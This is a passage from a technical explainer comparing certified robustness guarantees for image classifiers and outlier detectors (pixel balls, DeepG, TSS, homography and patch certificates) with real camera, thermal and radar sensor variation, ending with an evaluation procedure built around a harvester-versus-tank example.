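| Noise with a standard deviation of one level | about 0.014 | 0.22 | no | yes | no |
| 5% more gain, every value at 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.2 | no | no | no |
| One-pixel shift of a vertical edge with contrast 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.9 | no | no | no |

Even rounding pixel values typically moves an image twice as far as DISTRO's certified radius of 0.03. At a radius large enough to cover rounding, the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

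An image outside the certified region has no proof, but the detector may still handle it correctly. In DISTRO's smoothed classifier, for example, the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.12, and adding sensor noise of one level (0.004) raises the total only to 0.12006. The smoothed confidence, averaged over the sensor noise, therefore hardly changes, although almost every noisy image lies outside the certified radius.

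Interval bound propagation works with any box, so the certified region can also allow a different change at each pixel. A box that covers gain errors of up to 5% would let a pixel at 0.8 range from 0.76 to 0.84, but a pixel at 0.1 only from 0.095 to 0.105. A uniform ball would need a radius of 0.05 to cover the brightest possible pixels and would include many images that no gain error produces.

### Cameras

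Light reaches a camera in separate photons, so the count varies even if the scene does not. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N. Electronic read noise r, also measured in electrons, gives a total of

$$s = \sqrt{N + r^2}.$$

If white corresponds to 10,000 electrons and read noise is negligible, a white pixel has a standard deviation of 100 electrons, or 2.55 grey levels, which equals the radius of the ε = 0.01 ball. At a quarter of that brightness, the standard deviation is 1.3 levels. Shorter exposures collect fewer electrons, so the relative noise is higher.

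Shrinking the photograph reduces the noise. If the camera records the harvester at 256 × 256 pixels and the classifier receives 32 × 32, each new pixel averages 64 old ones. Independent noise of 2.55 levels falls to 0.32, and practically all pairs of images are then within 0.01 of each other. An evaluator should therefore measure noise after cropping and resizing.

Averaging does not reduce a gain error, because all 64 pixels change together. A pixel at 0.8 stays within 0.01 of its original value only if the gain changes by less than 1.25%, and within 8/255 only if it changes by less than 3.9%. When a cloud passes, automatic exposure can easily change the gain by more than 3.9%.

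Averaging reduces the effect of small movements, but often not enough. A one-pixel shift in the original image becomes an eighth of a pixel after shrinking. At an edge with a contrast of 0.6, this can change a pixel value by 0.075, more than twice 8/255.

### Thermal infrared

A thermal camera's software maps a range of temperatures to pixel values. If a 20 °C range fills the scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to 0.2 °C and a radius of 8/255 to 0.63 °C.

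If each pixel has a random error of 0.05 °C, two 32 × 32 images of the same motionless object have less than a 1% chance of differing by at most 0.01 at every pixel, but the differences practically always stay within 8/255. A calibration drift of 1 °C shifts every pixel by 0.05, which puts the image outside the balls of both radii.

Changes in the object itself affect the pixels much more. If the harvester's engine cover warms by 10 °C after the engine starts, the corresponding pixels change by 0.5. Automatic scaling can change the rest of the image as well. If a hot exhaust doubles the image's 20 °C temperature range, the software halves the values of all the other pixels, so a pixel at 0.8 drops to 0.4. A fixed temperature scale would prevent this, but the engine cover's warming would still move the image outside any useful pixel ball.

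### Synthetic aperture radar and speckle

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes recorded along a flight path into an image. Each pixel contains many small reflectors whose echoes add up or cancel, which produces a grainy pattern called speckle. For a single look, meaning one image without averaging, the standard model for a uniform surface with mean intensity μ is an exponential distribution:

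$$f(I) = \frac{1}{\mu}e^{-I/\mu}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \mu.$$

If the mean intensity μ is 0.2 on the pixel scale, two independent looks at the same patch of ground differ by at most 0.01 at 4.9% of pixels and by at most 8/255 at 14.5%. For a 32 × 32 image, the second look lies inside the ball of either radius around the first only if all 1,024 pixels stay within that limit, and the probability of this is practically zero.

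Averaging L independent looks divides the standard deviation of the speckle by √L but lowers the resolution. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is the same for bright and dark surfaces, about 5.6 decibels for a single look. If pixel values from 0 to 1 cover 50 decibels, this is 0.11, or eleven times the ε of 0.01. About 1,200 looks would be needed for 95% of averaged images to lie within 0.01 of the speckle-free value at every pixel, and about 130 looks for them to lie within 8/255.

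A calibration error of one decibel changes intensity by 26%. On the logarithmic scale, this is a shift of 0.02, which is outside the smaller ball but inside the larger one.

Unlike camera noise, speckle repeats if a radar images an unchanged scene from exactly the same position. A fixed radar could therefore produce very similar images of a parked harvester, while an aircraft on a slightly different path would record a new speckle pattern.

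Recent work has tested outlier detection on radar images but has not addressed these radii. *GEPC* (2026) treats patches of open sea as in-distribution and patches containing ships as outliers. It feeds the logarithms of the radar values to a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs, without retraining it on radar images. Its task of recognizing a ship against water also differs from distinguishing a harvester from a tank.

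MSTAR, a collection of measured radar images of military vehicles, is closer to the running example. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) studies ten MSTAR classes together with SAMPLE, a set of simulated versions of the same images. One of the paper's test sets shows two of the ten classes from a much higher elevation angle (30°), which shortens their radar shadows. A distance-aware detector might reject these vehicles even though they belong to known classes and are therefore not outliers.

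It is unclear whether anyone has computed certified confidence bounds for outliers in radar or thermal images.

### Changes that no small ball describes

Moving around the harvester reveals hidden surfaces. Snow covers some surfaces, camouflage netting breaks up the outline, and a printed patch can replace part of the image. Each of these changes many pixels by a large amount.

Enlarging the ball does not solve this. With a radius of 0.5, a ball around a uniform mid-grey image contains every possible image, including every image of a tank. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a large enough ball may contain the images produced by a change of viewpoint, but the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

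A better approach is to describe the change by its physical parameters. A rotation has only one, the angle, and all pixels move together as it varies. The certificate then has to cover a curve through the space of images instead of a 3,072-dimensional ball.

### DeepG: certified rotations and shifts

DeepG, introduced by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, encloses this curve between straight lines. For each pixel, it finds two lines that bound the pixel's value p(θ) at every angle θ in an interval:

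$$\underline a\,\theta + \underline b \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \overline a\,\theta + \overline b.$$

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepG's three steps. DeepG first rotates the image by a sample of angles and fits the lines to the resulting pixel values. It then bounds how fast the gap between the pixel value and each line can change. Finally, it moves the lines outward far enough to cover the angles between the samples.

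For the lower line, let r(θ) be the gap $p(\theta)-\underline a\theta-\underline b$. DeepG divides the interval into pieces of width w with midpoints $\theta_i$. If the gap changes by at most L per degree, it is never smaller than

$$\min_i\, r(\theta_i) - \frac{Lw}{2}.$$

If the gap is nonnegative at every midpoint, then with L = 0.3 per degree and pieces of 0.02°, moving the line down by 0.003 is enough. A verifier then passes the lines through the network. Because the lines depend on θ, the verifier keeps some of the information about how the pixels move together, which a box would discard.

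Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG and compared it with Super-DeepG, their faster version for graphics cards. They used 100 test images for each task:

| Data and change | Clean accuracy | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation within ±30° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| Digits, shifts of up to one pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 460.9 | 1.34 |
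| CIFAR-10, rotation within ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |

"Certified" is the share of images that the classifier provably labels correctly throughout the range. The second row covers the one-pixel shifts that lie far outside the ℓ∞ balls. Even a 1° rotation moves a point at the border of a 32 × 32 image by 0.28 pixels, enough to change a pixel value by 0.17 at an edge with a contrast of 0.6.

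Larger and more varied images are harder to certify. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations within ±5° on a network without geometric training. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) developed a verifier fast enough to use during training, and also verified an autonomous driving network. In the comparison by Cohen and colleagues, a network trained with this verifier had a clean accuracy of 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and was certified on 63.2% of images for rotations within ±10°. On an ordinary network, the verifier certified at most 23% of images, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

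### TSS: smoothing over transformations

Transformation-specific smoothing (*TSS*; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) averages a classifier's output over randomly transformed copies of an image. It applies randomized smoothing to transformation parameters such as brightness or blur instead of to individual pixel values.

The simplest case is a transformation for which two applications equal a single one. For example, brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3. The certified radius has the same form as for pixel noise, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, with σ now the standard deviation of the random brightness shifts. With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the certified shift is 0.51. Adding 0.4 to every value of a CIFAR image is within this limit and moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 22, hundreds of times DISTRO's radius. The certificate can cover such a large distance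 because it applies to only one direction, a uniform change in brightness.

Rotation and scaling need an extra step because they interpolate between pixels. Rotating by 10° and then by 5° gives a slightly different image from rotating once by 15°. TSS therefore rotates the image by many closely spaced angles and computes an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image to the nearest of these samples. If the smoothed classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius larger than M around every sample, the certificates cover the entire range of angles.

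Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset. An ordinary classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

| Change | Range, CIFAR-10 | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Range, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Certified, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Shift | up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% |
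| Gaussian blur, squared radius | up to 16 | 63.6% | up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Rotation | ±10° | 70.6% | ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

The brightness certificate lowers accuracy only slightly, while the rotation certificate on ImageNet lowers it by 28 points. For CIFAR-10 rotations within ±30°, TSS certified 63.6% and DeepG 10.6%. However, the TSS certificates have a small probability of being wrong, and the base networks were trained differently.

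When Li and colleagues combined blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, certified accuracy was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet, even though they used a smaller range for each change. Real conditions usually change several of these at once, so the combined figures are more useful to an operator.

The modelled changes are also simpler than the real ones. The brightness certificate allows pixel values above white or below black, but a real sensor cuts them off at those limits. Simulated shifts fill the empty border with a mirror image of the picture, where a moving camera would show new scenery.

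*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to pixelation and other kinds of blur, with lower certified accuracy. Weather is harder to certify because a few parameters can't describe every snowfall, so Li and colleagues tested TSS without certificates on a set of corrupted images that includes fog, snow and frost. At the highest severity, TSS classified 67.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet it classified 21.9% correctly, compared with 25.7% for AugMix, which provides no certificates.

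### Camera motion

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones. For a flat scene, however, the new view follows exactly from the old one. If R is the camera's rotation, t its movement, n the direction perpendicular to the surface, d the distance to the surface and K a matrix describing the lens, the mapping between the two views is

$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\Big)K^{-1}.$$

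Durand and colleagues use this mapping, called a homography, to compute bounds on each pixel, much as DeepG does for rotations within the image plane. The formula holds for any scene if the camera turns without moving, because t is then zero. If the camera moves, the formula requires a flat scene. A road sign or a runway is roughly flat, but a harvester isn't, and a new camera position can reveal parts of it that were hidden.

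Durand and colleagues certified only 25% of digit images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic signs for turns of up to 5° to one side. They also certified a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, but only on 16% of images for movements within 10 cm and 1% for rotations within 1°.

None of these networks was trained for camera motion, so there is room for improvement. A failed proof is weak evidence of a real error, because the bounds include images that no camera position produces. Many checks on traffic signs also ran out of time.

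Three-dimensional scenes need a detailed model of the surroundings. The indoor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses dense point clouds to compute what a camera would see from each position. Its example ranges, a movement of 0.00001 m (0.01 mm) and a rotation of 0.00025°, are far smaller than the vibration of any vehicle-mounted camera.

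### Patches

A patch may completely change a small area of an image but leaves the rest unchanged. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines a certifiable defense as one whose guarantee holds against every attack within the allowed patch area, including attacks designed later.

PatchCleanser, one such defense, covers parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the entire patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct label under every mask and every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final label.

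Ordinary classifiers often fail this condition because they weren't trained on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains on such images and raises the share of traffic signs certified against patches covering 2.4% of the image from 1.7% to 53.5% for one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for another. Clean accuracy with the defense falls by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image requires 666 passes through the network. All the patches are digital, so the tests don't include the effects of printing, lighting or viewing angle.

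Other defenses are faster. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a defense that predicts two to five times slower than a standard network and has similar accuracy on unattacked images.

"Detection" has a different meaning in the patch-robustness literature. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, guarantee an alarm when a patch has changed the label of a certified image. The guarantee does not cover an unpatched harvester misclassified as a tank.

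### From known objects to outliers

All these certificates protect the labels of known objects. No published work seems to use geometric, camera-motion or patch certificates to bound the confidence on an outlier, but much of the same mathematics would apply.

Super-DeepG adds the transformation as a layer in front of an existing network. Adding this layer before ProoD's discriminator would let a verifier bound the in-distribution probability over a range of rotations. ProoD's mixing formula would then turn this into a bound on confidence. That bound might be loose, because the discriminator's training covered only pixel balls.

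The bound on smoothed confidence applies directly to brightness shifts. If the harvester's highest average class probability is 0.20 over random brightness shifts with σ = 0.4, the smoothed confidence is at most 0.37 for any shift up to 0.2, or 51 grey levels. This figure doesn't account for sampling error or clipping at black or white.

Masks could be used to certify that confidence stays low when a patch is added to an image. A detector could compute the confidence under each mask and use the lowest value as its score. For any patched harvester, one mask hides the whole patch, so that masked image is the same as it would be without the patch. If confidence on the original harvester is at most 30% under every mask, the score for any patched version is also at most 30%. However, confidence on a tank must stay high under every mask, or the detector will reject the tank.

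### A check an evaluator could run

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certified robustness is still far from ready for wide deployment. An evaluator can judge how much a particular certificate contributes by comparing its certified region with the sensor's measured variation.

1. Collect unfamiliar objects that played no part in training the detector or choosing its threshold, and record a reference image of each.
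2. Record each object again under several realistic conditions. Process all images exactly as the detector would, including cropping and scaling.
3. Measure the largest pixel difference between each repeat and its reference, or the Euclidean distance for an ℓ2 certificate.
4. Compute the certified bound around each reference. A repeat has a guarantee only if it lies inside the region and the bound is below the acceptance threshold.
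5. Run the detector on all other repeats and count how many it accepts.

Suppose an evaluator tests 300 harvesters, tractors and cranes with a certificate for a radius of 8/255, recording one repeat per object and condition. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the ball | Inside and certified below the threshold | Tested without a guarantee | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | 297 | 120 | 180 | 2 |
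| Different exposure | 84 | 30 | 270 | 11 |
| Different camera position | 0 | 0 | 300 | 27 |

In the first row, 99% of repeats are inside the ball, but only 40% have a useful guarantee. For ProoD at the usual threshold, almost every entry in the useful guarantee column would be zero.

The detector accepted 1.1%, 4.1% and 9.0% of the remaining repeats in the three conditions. If future objects and conditions come from the same source, the true rates are below about 3.5%, 6.7% and 12%, with 95% confidence. This statistical estimate requires many different objects, because an evaluator would learn little about tractors from 300 pictures of one harvester.

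If many repeats fall just outside the ball, the evaluator can recompute the certificate at a larger radius, which reduced ProoD's guaranteed AUC only slightly on CIFAR-10. A larger ball will not help with the different camera position, which needs geometric certificates or more testing. Ordinary repeats also don't include deliberate deception, so testers should try to fool the detector with paint, netting and printed patches.

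The evaluator should also record known vehicles under the same conditions, because a detector that rejects every image would otherwise get a perfect score.
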